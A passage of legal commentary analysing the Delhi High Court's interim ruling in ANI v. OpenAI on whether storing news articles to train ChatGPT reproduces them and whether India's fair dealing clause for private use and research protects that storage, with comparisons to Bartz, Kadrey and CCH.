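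Rao cited two American rulings in support. He said the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* had rejected the same argument about non-expressive use, and that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had found that Anthropic chose books for their expressive qualities. Both courts still accepted a fair use defence for training, so the rulings help ANI only on whether a developer needs a defence, which was the issue at this stage.

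### Why temporary storage counts

Justice Bansal began with the 1994 amendment, which added electronic storage to the clause. He read it as expanding the copyright owner's right so that the right kept pace with technology. He considered the resulting language very wide. It does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and section 51 makes the purpose of storage irrelevant. According to the Delhi High Court, storing a literary work electronically for any length of time is therefore reproduction, and it infringes unless section 52 protects it.

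The judge did not directly answer Scaria's and Flux Labs' point about the word "including", but it can be answered from the wording itself. If storing a work is one way of reproducing it, a developer who stores a whole article has reproduced it without doing anything further.

Other parts of the Act support the same conclusion. Section 52 permits a non-commercial library to store an electronic copy for preservation, and an explanation added in 2012 permits electronic storage for private use or research. Parliament would have had little reason to exempt these copies if storage infringed only when the public could access the work. It also exempted certain transient copies, which suggests it thought temporary copies would otherwise infringe. The finding on storage is therefore one of the better-supported parts of the ruling.

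OpenAI's request for a purposive reading was less persuasive. In one case it cited, *State of Maharashtra v. Praful B. Desai* (2003), the Supreme Court read an older statute broadly to accommodate a new technology, allowing a witness to testify by video link. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted a narrow reading of words that Parliament had added with computers in mind.

OpenAI may also keep the files for longer than "temporary" suggests. When ANI asked for its works to be deleted, OpenAI objected that deletion would conflict with its duty under American law to preserve training data. That objection makes sense only if OpenAI still has such data. The judge left for trial whether the storage is permanent. Permanence doesn't affect whether OpenAI made a copy, but it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do with that copy.

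### What became of the non-expressive use argument

The judge recorded several parties' argument about non-expressive use, but he did not use the term in his own analysis of storage and fair dealing. He still rejected, in effect, the argument that non-expressive use involves no reproduction. Under his reading of section 14, the purpose of storage is irrelevant, so it cannot help OpenAI that it stored the articles to learn grammar and word patterns.

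That seems right, because the argument confuses what a developer copies with what it learns from the copy. Suppose a linguist photocopies a novel to count how many of its sentences begin with "and". The count takes nothing from the novelist, but the photocopy is still a copy of the novel, so the linguist would need a defence to copyright infringement, and may have a strong one.

The facts behind the argument did help OpenAI when the judge considered section 52. He gave weight to the fact that only the models, and no human outsiders, have access to the stored articles. OpenAI uses the argument in a similar way in the United States. In its New York dispute with book authors, OpenAI (2026) presents its use of "non-expressive aspects" of published works as part of a defence to copying, under the second fair use factor (the nature of the copyrighted work).

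Whether training involves reproduction matters more in India than in America, because India's fair dealing exception covers only the purposes listed in the statute. If training involved no reproduction, OpenAI would not have to show that it serves one of those purposes. If the Division Bench holds that training is neither private use nor research, OpenAI would have good reason to revive its argument under section 14 that training involves no reproduction.

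### Whether tokens and vectors are copies

The finding on storage covers the articles as OpenAI first saves them. ANI wanted the judge to treat the later stages of processing as copying too. It described tokens, the numbered fragments of a text, as a numerical representation of its articles, and argued that vectors, which represent the meaning of tokens, are at least an adaptation. The Act reserves adaptations to the owner and defines them to include uses that rearrange or alter a work. Rao argued that both tokens and vectors fall within "any material form".

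OpenAI replied that the vectors are equivalent to a dictionary and are not further copies, adaptations or translations of the articles. Ramanujan thought that reproducing ANI's works during training is prima facie infringement, whether the copy is in text or in numerical tokens. But he said that tokenisation and vectorisation raise technical issues that only a trial can settle.

The judge did not decide the point. The closest he came was a remark that OpenAI never makes the training data available to anyone "either in its natural language or tokenized form". This suggests that he thought of a tokenised article as the same data in another form, but he made the remark to explain why the use was private.

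ANI has the better case that a tokenised article is still a copy. Mahajan argues that converting an article into numbers removes the expression that copyright protects, but every text file on a computer is already stored as numbers, and section 14 expressly covers electronic storage. A tokenised article is like a message in Morse code, because anyone with the key can restore the text.

OpenAI's position is stronger on the model's permanent table of vectors, which does not record the order of words in any article. But while the model processes an ANI sentence, the computer briefly holds a row of vectors in the order of that sentence, which is closer to a copy. At trial, the court would have to distinguish the table from the row, and the parties' phrase "vector database" tends to obscure the difference.

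Whether tokenised versions of ANI's articles are also copies made no difference in July, because one admitted copy was enough to require a defence. It could matter if ANI wins at trial. An order to delete the articles would achieve little if OpenAI could keep the tokenised versions, so ANI would also need a ruling that those versions are copies.

### The exceptions for transient and incidental copies

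Two clauses of section 52, separate from fair dealing, protect some of the short-lived copies that computers constantly make. Section 52(1)(b) covers transient or incidental storage "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public". An internet provider relies on an exception like this when its equipment briefly holds a web page on the way to a reader.

Mahajan relies on the *MySpace* case, in which "transient" meant temporary and "incidental" meant subordinate to something more significant. She thinks scraped text could qualify as both if the developer keeps it only until it has been converted for training. The converted dataset is harder to defend because, in her account, it lasts as long as anyone keeps the model, so it is not transient, and she doubts that permanent storage can be incidental. European law, by comparison, requires even an incidental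 copy to be temporary and to disappear without human intervention. She concludes that the exception would be a weak defence for training data.

Section 52(1)(b) covers storage that is part of transmitting a work, and a training file is not a step in delivering an article to anyone. The exception would therefore probably not apply even if OpenAI deleted the file within a second of using it.

Section 52(1)(c) covers transient or incidental storage for providing "electronic links, access or integration". It does not apply if the owner has expressly prohibited such links or access, or if the person storing the work has reason to believe the copy is infringing. If the owner complains in writing, the person storing the work must stop facilitating access for 21 days, and may resume if no court order arrives within that time. These rules suit a search engine or hosting service, but training does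 not give anyone a link or access to ANI's report. The clause is a more plausible defence for the temporary copies that ChatGPT's search function makes when it finds and links to a page, but ANI had not pleaded a claim about those copies.

The judge did not rule on the exceptions in section 52(1)(b) or (c), and he cited (c) only to compare its wording with that of the fair dealing clause. TechnoLlama reports that OpenAI also argued that its copies were temporary or incidental, and that the judge did not need to consider this once he had found the use private. The judgment, however, identifies section 52(1)(a) as OpenAI's only defence. In the arguments it records, only Ramanujan and the Indian Music Industry raise section 52(1)(b), contending that it does not cover training.

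OpenAI could therefore avoid liability only if its copying was fair dealing under section 52(1)(a). Michael Geist's *From CCH to ChatGPT* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the finding that temporary copies count. Without the fair dealing defence, OpenAI would have infringed ANI's copyright simply by saving the articles.

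## Whether training is private use or research

Justice Bansal began his fair dealing analysis by applying what he called the purpose test to decide whether OpenAI stored ANI's articles for a purpose listed in section 52(1)(a). He held, prima facie, that training ChatGPT's models on stored articles is "private or personal use, including research". ANI had argued that this phrase excludes commercial use, that the defence requires a lawful copy, and that a company training a model is neither acting privately nor doing research.

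### How Parliament reworded the clause

| Year | Purpose | Works covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | "research or private study" | Literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works |
| 1994 | "private use, including research" | The same, but not computer programmes |
| 2012 | "private or personal use, including research" | Any work except a computer programme |

The 1957 version listed research and private study as alternatives, so study had to be private but research did not. Parliament dropped "study" in 1994. The Delhi High Court quotes the notes to that year's bill, which attribute the change to a fear that "an unduly narrow interpretation" of "private study" could lead to harassment of the public. In 2012 Parliament added "or personal" and the Explanation on electronic storage.

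The judge concluded that the amendments had widened the clause. He was right about the wording, since a person can use a work without studying it. Critics dispute whom Parliament meant to benefit. Chaitanya Kumar Verma, an in-house lawyer at a venture capital fund, argues in Bar and Bench's *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?* that the 1994 change protected ordinary people who copied things casually, and that the 2012 change reinforced this. The notes support Verma on the motive, because a news agency that sues OpenAI is not harassing the public. But courts normally start with the statute's wording, which does not expressly limit private use to individuals.

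The 1994 amendment also made research, previously a separate purpose, part of private use. The judge did not discuss this change, although it weakens the Canadian precedent he relied on most.

### Section 52 as a statement of users' rights

ANI and its supporters argued that section 52 is an exception to the owner's rights, so judges should read it narrowly. OpenAI wanted a broad reading. Justice Bansal agreed with OpenAI, writing at paragraph 167 that section 52 "independently defines the rights/privileges of a user" and calls for a "broad and liberal interpretation". This affects the rest of the analysis, because a judge who sees section 52 as a user's right rather than an exception will tend to read an ambiguous word such as "private" in the user's favour.

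His main Indian authority was *University of Oxford v. Narendera Publishing House* (2008), in which an academic publisher sued companies whose guide books reproduced excerpts from its books. The Delhi High Court held that courts must read section 52 liberally, in line with the aims of copyright law, while still discouraging blatant plagiarism. A Division Bench did not disturb that finding.

The appeal judgment, *University of Cambridge v. B.D. Bhandari* (2011), is less helpful to OpenAI than Justice Bansal suggests. He thought that, read as a whole, it did not treat section 52 as an exception. Yet a passage he quotes elsewhere in his judgment states that "all the cases of fair dealing are infringements", and Adarsh Ramanujan cited the same decision for the opposite view. Justice Bansal also relied on *University of Oxford v. Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016), about a photocopying shop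 at Delhi University. He noted that counsel in that case had agreed that section 52 is not an exception to section 51, but a concession by counsel is weaker authority than a court's decision. In Supreme Court Observer's *Public Interest, copyright and fair dealing*, however, the intellectual property lawyer Aparajita Lath reads the *Rameshwari* ruling as itself describing the permitted acts as users' rights.

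The phrase "user's right" comes from *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers had sued because a law library photocopied their material for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada held that fair dealing is an integral part of copyright law and that courts must not interpret it restrictively. It also held that lawyers who look things up for paying clients are doing research. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, describes *CCH* as the foundation of the Delhi ruling on fair dealing. He adds that India's Supreme Court had already drawn on *CCH* when it set the standard of originality in *Modak*.

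Justice Bansal treated the Canadian and Indian clauses as equivalent, but the Canadian clause applied in *CCH* covered "research or private study", wording that India adopted in 1957 and abandoned ten years before *CCH*. The Canadian court was interpreting a clause that listed research separately when it held that research need not be private. It also endorsed a "fair and balanced reading" of owners' and users' rights, which is less generous to users than a "broad and liberal" one, and left the defendant to prove that its dealing was fair.

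### Whether a profit-making company can use the clause

ANI argued that OpenAI could not claim private use because it copied articles to improve a product and earn revenue from it. At paragraphs 176 to 179, the judge compared the clause with others in section 52. Several of them expressly exclude commercial use:

- clause (ad) lets people copy a computer programme they legally obtained, for "non-commercial personal use";
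- clause (k)(ii) lets clubs play recordings if they do not operate for profit;
- clause (l) lets amateur groups perform a work to a non-paying audience or for a religious institution;
- clauses (n) and (o) let non-commercial public libraries make certain copies.

Clause (a) has no such limit, and the judge declined to read one into it. He pointed out that its other purposes are often commercial. A critic may earn a fee for a book review, and a news agency that reports current events for profit can still rely on fair dealing.

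The comparison with clause (ad) is his best argument. If "personal use" already meant non-commercial use, Parliament would have had no reason to put "non-commercial" in front of it. The examples of the critic and the news agency are weaker. They show that fair dealing can earn money, but not that private use can, because, as Ramanujan observed, the words "private" and "personal" do not appear in the parts of the clause on reviews and news reporting.

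ANI's main precedent was *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House*, an earlier Delhi High Court decision. Jiwan had published a national school board's past examination papers without a licence and argued that readers would use them for research or private study. The court held that the defence protects the person doing the research, not a publisher exploiting the book commercially. ANI also cited *Tips Industries v. Wynk Music* (2019), in which a streaming service unsuccessfully relied on its customers' private listening.

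Justice Bansal distinguished both cases because those companies supplied the works to customers, while OpenAI keeps ANI's articles inside its own training process. Verma objects that all three companies copied works without permission to make money from a large user base, and compares calling this private use to a restaurant calling a dinner for 10,000 customers private.

The judge has the better argument on these precedents. Jiwan sold the papers and Wynk streamed the songs, and each tried to defend itself by pointing to its customers' purpose, whereas OpenAI relies on its own purpose and, according to the provisional findings, does not deliver ANI's articles to anyone. *CCH* is harder to reconcile with *Jiwan* because the library in *CCH* made copies for other people's research. The judge relied on *CCH* and distinguished *Jiwan* without comparing the two.

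Sudheendra, writing on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, welcomes this part of the ruling as more liberal than American law, in which a commercial purpose still counts under the first fair use factor. Under the ruling, whether a use is commercial does not decide the purpose test, but the judge still considered competition with ANI when he assessed fairness. Sudheendra therefore goes too far in suggesting that commercial use is now effectively irrelevant to fair dealing.

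### Two readings of the Explanation

ANI, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry argued that fair dealing protects only someone who stores a lawful copy. They relied on the Explanation that Parliament added in 2012. It is a single sentence in three parts:

1. "The storing of any work in any electronic medium" for the purposes in the clause,
2. including, for the same purposes, "incidental storage of any computer programme which is not itself an infringing copy",
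3. "shall not constitute infringement of copyright".

The dispute is about what "which is not itself an infringing copy" describes.

OpenAI reads the condition that a copy not be infringing as describing the nearest noun, "computer programme". On this reading, the words between the commas are an aside, and without them the provision still states that storing any work for a listed purpose is not infringement. The aside covers software that a researcher happens to save along with a work, such as the code in a web page, as long as the software is not pirated.

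ANI read the words as describing "any work", so the Explanation would protect the electronic storage of an article only if the stored copy was not infringing. It argued that "itself" refers to that copy. It also pointed out that the main clause excludes computer programmes, and that an explanation cannot grant a right that the clause withholds. The Indian Music Industry added that "including" links the two parts and that commas do not control the meaning.

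The judge adopted OpenAI's reading, which is more natural because ANI's applies the condition to a noun near the start of the sentence instead of the noun beside it. ANI also argued that the Explanation protects only "incidental" storage, so keeping articles permanently would infringe, but "incidental" is also part of the aside. The judge read the Explanation as covering both temporary and permanent storage, as long as the dealing is fair.

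His reply to ANI's point about computer programmes is less convincing. He said the Explanation does not expand protection for them. On its natural reading, however, it protects the incidental storage of a lawful programme, which the main clause would exclude. That small inconsistency is easier to accept than ANI's rearrangement of the sentence.

Other clauses support him. Clauses (aa), (ab) and (ad), which all concern computer programmes, require a lawful or legally obtained copy. Clause (c), on electronic links, applies to other works and expressly mentions infringing copies. Parliament evidently included such a condition where it wanted one.

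He also said that, on ANI's reading, a researcher in a public library could photocopy a page but could not scan and save it. This is a good objection to the reading that the stored copy itself must be non-infringing, since an unlicensed scan would not qualify and the Explanation would protect very little. But it does not rebut the narrower argument that only the source must be lawful. The library's book is a lawful source, so on that argument the researcher could both photocopy and scan it.

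The judge could have left the question open, because ANI did not allege that OpenAI had used pirated copies or bypassed a paywall, and he found in any event that OpenAI had taken the articles from ANI's free website. Verma accuses him of confusing freedom to read with permission to copy. That seems unfair, because he had already held that storing a free article infringes unless section 52 protects it, and he treated free access only as evidence that the source was lawful.

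That evidence may also be incomplete. Archives such as Common Crawl may include pages that reproduced an ANI report without a licence. If ANI's reading were correct, a developer would have to know where each copy came from.

### Whether a company's closed dataset is private

Ramanujan and ANI argued that only individuals can make "private or personal use". Ramanujan relied on the rule that words in a list should be read in light of the words around them, so "private" should mean something close to "personal". Justice Bansal turned to dictionaries, one of which defines "private" to include what belongs to or concerns a company. He concluded that the word covers closed groups and private companies even if "personal" covers only individuals, because "private" would otherwise be redundant.

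The redundancy argument also works against his own reading. If private use includes use by one person or by a company, it is hard to see what Parliament added with "personal" in 2012. Verma suggests that personal use is use for oneself and private use is use in one's own space, which gives each word a meaning without including companies. The reference to private companies is also misleading, because "private" there refers to ownership, and a state-owned company could keep a dataset just as secret.

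The judge found further support in *Academy of General Education v. B. Malini Mallya* (2009), a dispute over copyright in a ballet performed at an educational institution. He described the Supreme Court as holding that such a performance was private use. In the passage he quotes, however, the court said only that the injunction would not apply "if some performance or dance is carried out within the purview" of the clause. It did not find that any performance had met that condition. The remark does suggest that an institution can invoke the clause, which helps OpenAI, but Ramanujan thought it carried little weight because the court had made it without considering the point.

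The judge called OpenAI's use "purely private" because no outsider can view or download the stored articles. Ramanujan accepted that the training process is private but argued that the use is not, because OpenAI trains the models to serve the public.

The judge's approach would cover much ordinary business copying. Suppose a consultancy buys one copy of a market report and copies it for 500 employees. The employees are a closed group and no outsider sees the report, so the copying appears to be private use. The publisher could then object only that the dealing was unfair. Verma concludes that the judge has in effect abolished the rule against copying for companies that keep their copies to themselves. Verma overlooks the fairness test, but is right that the word "private" now excludes very little.

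### Whether training a model is research

The Act does not define research. Justice Bansal adopted a dictionary definition, "to study or investigate carefully", and observed that research is normally a closed activity that precedes a public result. A chemist does research before developing a drug, and a judge before writing a judgment. He considered training a form of research because it analyses the stored articles to generate new knowledge and advance AI.

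This largely answers Verma's argument that OpenAI cannot claim both private use, which keeps material restricted, and research, which benefits the world. A historian, for example, can keep their notes private and still sell the book that results from them.

It is harder to explain who does the research when a company trains a model. Justice Bansal cited *Blackwood v. A.N. Parasuraman*, a Madras High Court decision that quotes a definition of research as investigation "especially for the purpose of adding to human knowledge". He extended the word to machines by applying the doctrine of updating construction, under which courts read an old statute in the light of later technology. In *State v. S.J. Choudhary* (1996), for example, the Supreme Court allowed expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 provision about "science", although typewriters were practically unknown when that provision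 became law. Justice Bansal reasoned that machines now do research too, on human instructions and for human benefit. He compared this to a robot teacher, which he thought should be able to rely on the teaching exception.

A commentary from NUSRL Ranchi, an Indian law university, calls this the most novel step in the ruling and the comparison with *Choudhary* weak. That seems right. A typewriting expert, like a handwriting expert, is a person giving an opinion about a document. Treating a company's training run as research changes both who does the work and what the work is.

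Before the ruling, Shubhi Priyadarshi argued in Bar and Bench's *Fair dealing cannot be presumed* that research means studying a copyrighted work for its content, whereas training uses the work as statistical input. That definition is too narrow. A historian who charts how often newspapers printed the word "swadeshi" is doing research without studying the content of any one article.

The judge could have avoided the question of machine research by treating OpenAI's engineers as the researchers and their software as a tool. But he would then have had to decide where research ends and production begins, which the judgment does not do. Testing whether a new training method improves a model is research in the ordinary sense. Training the version that OpenAI sells looks more like production, as manufacturing pills is for a drug company.

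If OpenAI's use is private, it may not need to be research. The finding on research would matter more if the Division Bench held that a company cannot make private use of a work. OpenAI could then argue that "including" expands "private or personal use" to cover research that is not private. The Indian Music Industry argued that "including" narrows the phrase. If that is correct, OpenAI would also lose on research, because the research would have to be private or personal.

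### A paywall, a pirated book and a subscription

Suppose ANI put its metro report behind a paywall and OpenAI's crawler got around it. Under the judge's reading of the Explanation, OpenAI could still claim private use, because the source of the copy does not affect the purpose test. But ANI could invoke section 65A, which makes it an offence to bypass a technological protection measure intending to infringe copyright.

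Section 65A has an exception for purposes that the Act does not expressly prohibit. Byadwal (2026), in *DPIIT Working Report*, argues that this exception protects people who bypass a paywall for fair dealing. The post criticises a proposal by the DPIIT, the government department responsible for copyright policy, to require lawful access for AI training. If Byadwal is right, whether a developer could legally bypass a paywall would depend on whether the training was fair dealing. Byadwal leaves open whether developers with a commercial motive could use the exception.

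The choice between the two readings of the Explanation would matter more if the book were pirated. Under ANI's reading, a developer that downloaded a novel from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books, would lose its defence immediately. Under the judge's reading, it would pass the purpose test, as would a student who used the same file to write a review. Byadwal defends that result, arguing that fair dealing would otherwise be available only to people who can afford authorised copies.

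Justice Bansal might be less willing to accept it. To support his finding that OpenAI's source was lawful, he cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which an American court treated scanning lawfully acquired books as fair use, but not acquiring copies from shadow libraries. An Indian court could follow *Bartz* by treating piracy as unfair, without adopting ANI's reading of the Explanation.

On the judge's approach, OpenAI's earlier storage of articles can still be private even though it sells subscriptions to its models, because subscribers never receive the dataset. The storage would not be private if OpenAI sold the dataset, and might not be if it sold a model that had memorised the articles, since customers could then extract text that OpenAI was supposed to keep private. Evidence of memorisation at trial could therefore weaken OpenAI's defence to the training claim as well as support ANI's output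 claim.

The emphasis on secrecy could also put universities at an odd disadvantage. If a university trains a small model and publishes its dataset so that other researchers can check the work, the dataset is no longer private in the judge's sense. Unless research qualifies on its own, the university would have a weaker claim to the exception than a company that keeps its data secret.

### Whether the list is still closed

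Section 52 lists 33 permitted acts, by Lath's count, and introduces them with the word "namely". Ramanujan and the Federation of Indian Publishers took that word as proof that courts cannot add to the list. Justice Bansal did not claim to add to it, but Verma argues that he did so in effect, and that the ruling "quietly imports" American fair use.

The criticism is most persuasive when the findings are taken together, because they allow a company to copy whole works for profit, from any source, and keep them permanently, as long as nobody outside can read the files. Much of the copying inside businesses fits that description. The purpose test would then exclude little besides publishing, streaming and other ways of supplying works to the public, and judges would decide most cases by asking whether the use was fair. In practice, Indian law would come close to the American approach, which Parliament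 did not adopt.

Priyadarshi had warned that treating automated copying as research would create a text and data mining exception of the kind that the European Union and Japan introduced through legislation. Even the practising lawyers Bhalla and Singhal call the interpretation of section 52 very broad in their largely neutral summary, *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*.

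Sudheendra answers that a generous reading restores the balance on which copyright depends, because the Act protects users as well as owners. On this view, allowing commercial research reduces legal uncertainty for innovators, while a lawful-access condition would make people pay before they could use a right Parliament gave them. The clause's history offers some support, since Parliament widened it in 1994 specifically to prevent narrow interpretation. The list of permitted purposes would also still exclude some uses, because Jiwan and Wynk would fail the purpose test even on a generous reading.

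Geist sees the ruling as evidence that existing fair dealing law can handle AI training. He opposes a Canadian parliamentary committee's proposal to require consent for such training, which he thinks would override fair dealing. But he acknowledges that Canadian courts have not yet decided whether fair dealing covers AI training. The Canadian law firm Smart & Biggar says in *AI training copies blessed as fair use by U.S. court* that extending the user's right to machines would be a fundamental shift in Canadian law. *CCH* therefore supports Justice Bansal on research for profit, but not on research by machines.

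The Division Bench could narrow the ruling without excluding companies altogether by holding that a company's employees may copy works for research, but that training a model for sale is product development. OpenAI would then need evidence of what research its engineers used ANI's articles for. Limiting the defence to individuals acting for themselves would deny it to a salaried chemist who saves a journal article for work, which would be hard to reconcile with the word "research".

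## Whether the use was fair

After accepting that training counts as private use and research, Justice Bansal had to decide whether OpenAI had dealt fairly with ANI's articles. Indian courts have no single test of fairness, so he wrote one for this case and held, prima facie, that OpenAI passed every part of it. His finding that training does ANI no economic harm is the most open to challenge. ANI gave him almost no evidence of loss, but he did not answer ANI's point that OpenAI already pays other news organisations for licences.

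### The tests Indian courts have used

The Delhi High Court reviewed earlier Indian decisions and found that judges had chosen different tests to suit different facts:

| Case | What the court considered |
|---|---|
| *Blackwood v. A.N. Parasuraman* (Madras, 1958) | How much of the work the defendant reproduced, and how important that part was |
| *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News* (Delhi, 2008) | Commercial competition with the owner, whether the work was already public, and the amount and importance of what the defendant took |
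| *Narendera Publishing House* (Delhi, 2008) | Mainly whether the new work served a substantially different purpose |
| *Super Cassettes v. Chintamani Rao* (Delhi, 2011) | Proportionality, and whether the defendant had added any intellectual effort |
| *India TV v. Yashraj Films* (Delhi, 2012) | The four American factors, but only in a remark; the court decided the case on the triviality of the copying |

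The judge in *Narendera*, the dispute over guide books for students, borrowed most from United States law. He or she drew on the four fair use factors and called one idea within them, transformative use, crucial. A use is transformative if it gives the copied material a substantially different purpose or character. A guide book that explains how to solve a textbook's problems serves a different purpose from the textbook, so students are unlikely to buy one in place of the other. The judge added that if a use is transformative, it might not matter that the defendant copied the whole work.

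That last point is why the parties argued over American law. OpenAI stores entire articles, which is likely to count against it under any test that considers how much the defendant took. Transformative use could overcome that problem. Amit Sibal, for OpenAI, argued that four Indian decisions had adapted the American fair use factors and that training was highly transformative. ANI replied that the factors do not apply in India. The Digital News Publishers Association accepted them as a guide at most, and the Indian Music Industry pointed out that British and Australian courts had declined to import fair use.

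Both amici also thought the American test did not apply. Adarsh Ramanujan would have let it supplement the statute but not replace it. He preferred to ask how much OpenAI had copied and whether it meant to compete with ANI. He also noted that *Narendera* concerned the clause on criticism and review, which OpenAI does not rely on.

Justice Bansal saw no reason to confine the principles in the guide book case to reviews. He also recorded a "broad consensus" among counsel that the four American factors do not apply in India, which seems inconsistent with Sibal's argument. He then wrote his own factors, which Sudheendra describes as a mixture of the first and fourth American factors with public interest added.

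The new test does not consider how much of a work was taken, so the judge never had to answer the Indian Music Industry's argument that copying whole works could not be fair. The think tank IGAP had given him a possible answer: under *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the relevant amount is what reaches the public. That rule is sensible for training, which needs complete texts. Adopting it openly would have been easier to defend than dropping a question that several Indian courts had asked.

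In *Rameshwari*, the Delhi University photocopying case, a Division Bench held that American decisions applying the four factors have no persuasive value in India. Justice Bansal cited that holding but, a few pages later, relied on three such decisions. He could say that he used their reasoning about purpose without adopting their test, but ANI can fairly question that distinction before the Bench on appeal.

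### The three questions in paragraph 236

The judge's test consists of three questions:

1. Does OpenAI use ANI's works only to train the models behind ChatGPT?
2. Would that use create economic competition and prejudice ANI's legitimate interests, causing it actual or potential damage?
3. Do the functions that OpenAI performs through ChatGPT serve the overall public interest?

He considered these broadly in line with Article 9 of the Berne Convention, which lets countries permit copying in "certain special cases" if the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. They match Article 9 only loosely, because it does not mention the public interest and the judge did not ask separately about normal exploitation. A court might well regard selling licences to AI developers as a normal way for a news agency to exploit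 its archive.

He also did not explain what happens if the answers conflict. He did not need to in July, since he thought all three favoured OpenAI. But ANI could prove real losses at trial, and the ruling leaves open whether ChatGPT's public benefits would outweigh them.

To decide whether OpenAI uses the articles only for training, the judge relied on his earlier finding that ANI had not shown memorisation and on two documents that OpenAI had filed. The documents describe its models as trained to generate new responses and not to reproduce their training material. No one has cross-examined OpenAI on them. The judge also noted that ANI had given no example of any other use.

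That last statement is defensible if it covers only the files OpenAI stored for training, and its wording does refer to storage. But the judge had already concluded that ChatGPT produced ANI's examples through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and fetching an ANI article to answer a question is a use outside training. When he turned to competition, he considered the answers ChatGPT gives by searching. He therefore switched between two sets of copies in his fairness analysis without noting the change.

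### Whether ChatGPT replaces ANI's news

ANI argued that ChatGPT is an alternative to ANI's publications and shrinks ANI's market. It said ChatGPT's quotations and summaries keep readers away from ANI's website and reduce its advertising income. It also said OpenAI was closing off a business ANI might want to enter, since a news agency could use AI to sell summaries of its own reports.

The Digital News Publishers Association argued that a chatbot and a news service have the same ultimate purpose, which is to give the public accurate information. It relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the United States Supreme Court held that adding new expression to a work is not enough to make a use transformative.

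Justice Bansal concluded that ChatGPT's purpose is fundamentally different from ANI's and that its responses are not substitutes for ANI's articles. ANI reports and syndicates news, while ChatGPT helps people write, translate, do research, summarise documents and create images. He found that when someone asks ChatGPT about the news, it behaves like an AI-enabled search engine, giving a summary or snippets with a reference to the source.

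Counting ChatGPT's functions exaggerates how much it differs from a news service, because it can compete with one even if people mostly use it for other things. The useful comparison is between ChatGPT's answer about the day's news and what the user would otherwise have read. Arul George Scaria told the court it was undisputed that some people use ChatGPT to find out about events. Someone who learns from it that the Cabinet has approved a metro line may have no reason to open ANI's report.

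The judge could have given a better reason for his finding on substitution, which is that a chatbot competes lawfully with ANI if it takes only facts. But that finding would then depend on his finding about wording, which he based on little evidence. If ANI showed at trial that ChatGPT often follows its wording closely, ChatGPT's many other functions would do little to help OpenAI.

OpenAI's case is much stronger on ANI's wholesale business. Sibal argued that ChatGPT is no substitute for a subscription to a news agency, and that is plainly true for a television channel that needs footage or a newspaper that needs text it has permission to print. Harm to this business would more likely be indirect. A newspaper that lost online readers to chatbots might pay ANI less at its next renewal, or a small website might stop buying the feed and have a chatbot rewrite other outlets' reports. Both kinds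 of harm are plausible, but ANI did not prove either.

### The missing evidence of loss

The judge found only "bare averments", meaning unsupported assertions, that ANI had lost market share or subscription revenue because of OpenAI. ANI is responsible for this gap in the evidence. It needed OpenAI's records to prove what went into the models, but its own accounts would show whether subscribers had left or negotiated lower fees, and it had 16 months between filing the suit and the end of the hearings to produce them.

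His reasoning is still narrower than his question. He had asked about actual or potential damage, but then pointed to a lack of evidence that losses had already happened. He also looked for lost market share and subscriptions but did not mention advertising, which he had listed among ANI's sources of income earlier in the same analysis.

A fall in visits to ANI's website could come from a change in Google's rankings or a quiet period for news as easily as from ChatGPT. OpenAI's block on the website offers one possible test. If ChatGPT's search function had been taking readers from ANI, visits should have recovered somewhat after the block took effect, unless ChatGPT was finding the same reports on subscribers' sites. General evidence that people click on fewer links after reading an AI answer would help ANI less, because much of its income comes from subscribers rather than clicks.

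Even good traffic figures might measure the wrong harm. Readers lost to answers that ChatGPT composes by searching are evidence of harm from search, but the fair dealing defence in this ruling covers storage for training. ANI would have to show that training itself harmed it, either because training made ChatGPT a stronger competitor or because OpenAI should have paid for it.

In *CCH Canadian*, the defendant had to prove fairness, but in the Delhi ruling the lack of evidence of harm counted against ANI. That is understandable at the interim stage, when the applicant has to establish a prima facie case, but at trial ANI could argue that OpenAI must prove an absence of harm. Until a court accepts that argument, publishers would be wise to bring concrete evidence, as exchange4media concludes from the ruling.

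### The public benefit of ChatGPT

The judge described the public benefits of ChatGPT's models as "considerable". He listed access to information, education, scientific research, software development, translation and tools for people with disabilities, and linked them to a constitutional and statutory commitment to advancing knowledge. He cited no evidence in these paragraphs, though few people would deny that ChatGPT is useful for such things. Michael Geist counts the decision's treatment of market harm and the public interest among its valuable parts.

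The weakness is that the judge asked about everything ChatGPT does, whereas fair dealing concerns what OpenAI did with ANI's articles. ChatGPT would presumably translate a letter or correct a line of code about as well if it had never processed an ANI report, so the public gains little from OpenAI copying ANI's work in particular. OpenAI could reply that every copyright owner can say the same, and that a model trained on none of their works would be useless. That is a serious argument, but it would excuse copying for almost any successful product that needs many works.

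ANI also has a public interest on its side, which the judge did not weigh beyond remarking that owners' rights remain important. A chatbot can report a Cabinet decision only after a journalist has found out about it. If AI answers reduced the income that pays for reporting, the public would eventually have less news. ANI's lack of financial evidence weakens this argument too, because it depends on showing that such a decline is happening or likely.

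Sudheendra points out that much of the reasoning assumes ChatGPT is free to use, which is a choice OpenAI could reverse. He asks whether the law should require developers to keep a free version, or to release their models' weights (the trained parameters) so that others can build on them. The judge imposed no such condition. If OpenAI withdrew free access, the finding would be somewhat weaker, though people who paid would still get the research and accessibility benefits. Public interest was also one of the judge's reasons for refusing an injunction, which is a separate question from fairness.

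### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Justice Bansal relied mainly on two rulings of June 2025 for his view that training has a different purpose from the works used in it. The rulings came from two federal judges in Northern California, who both held that training a language model on books was fair use but disagreed on what counts as harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative". The authors argued that Claude would produce an explosion of competing works. He answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright law does not exist to protect authors from competition.

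Anthropic had also put pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library, and Judge Alsup held that this was not fair use. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to LexisNexis. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review Alsup's reasoning on training in that case.

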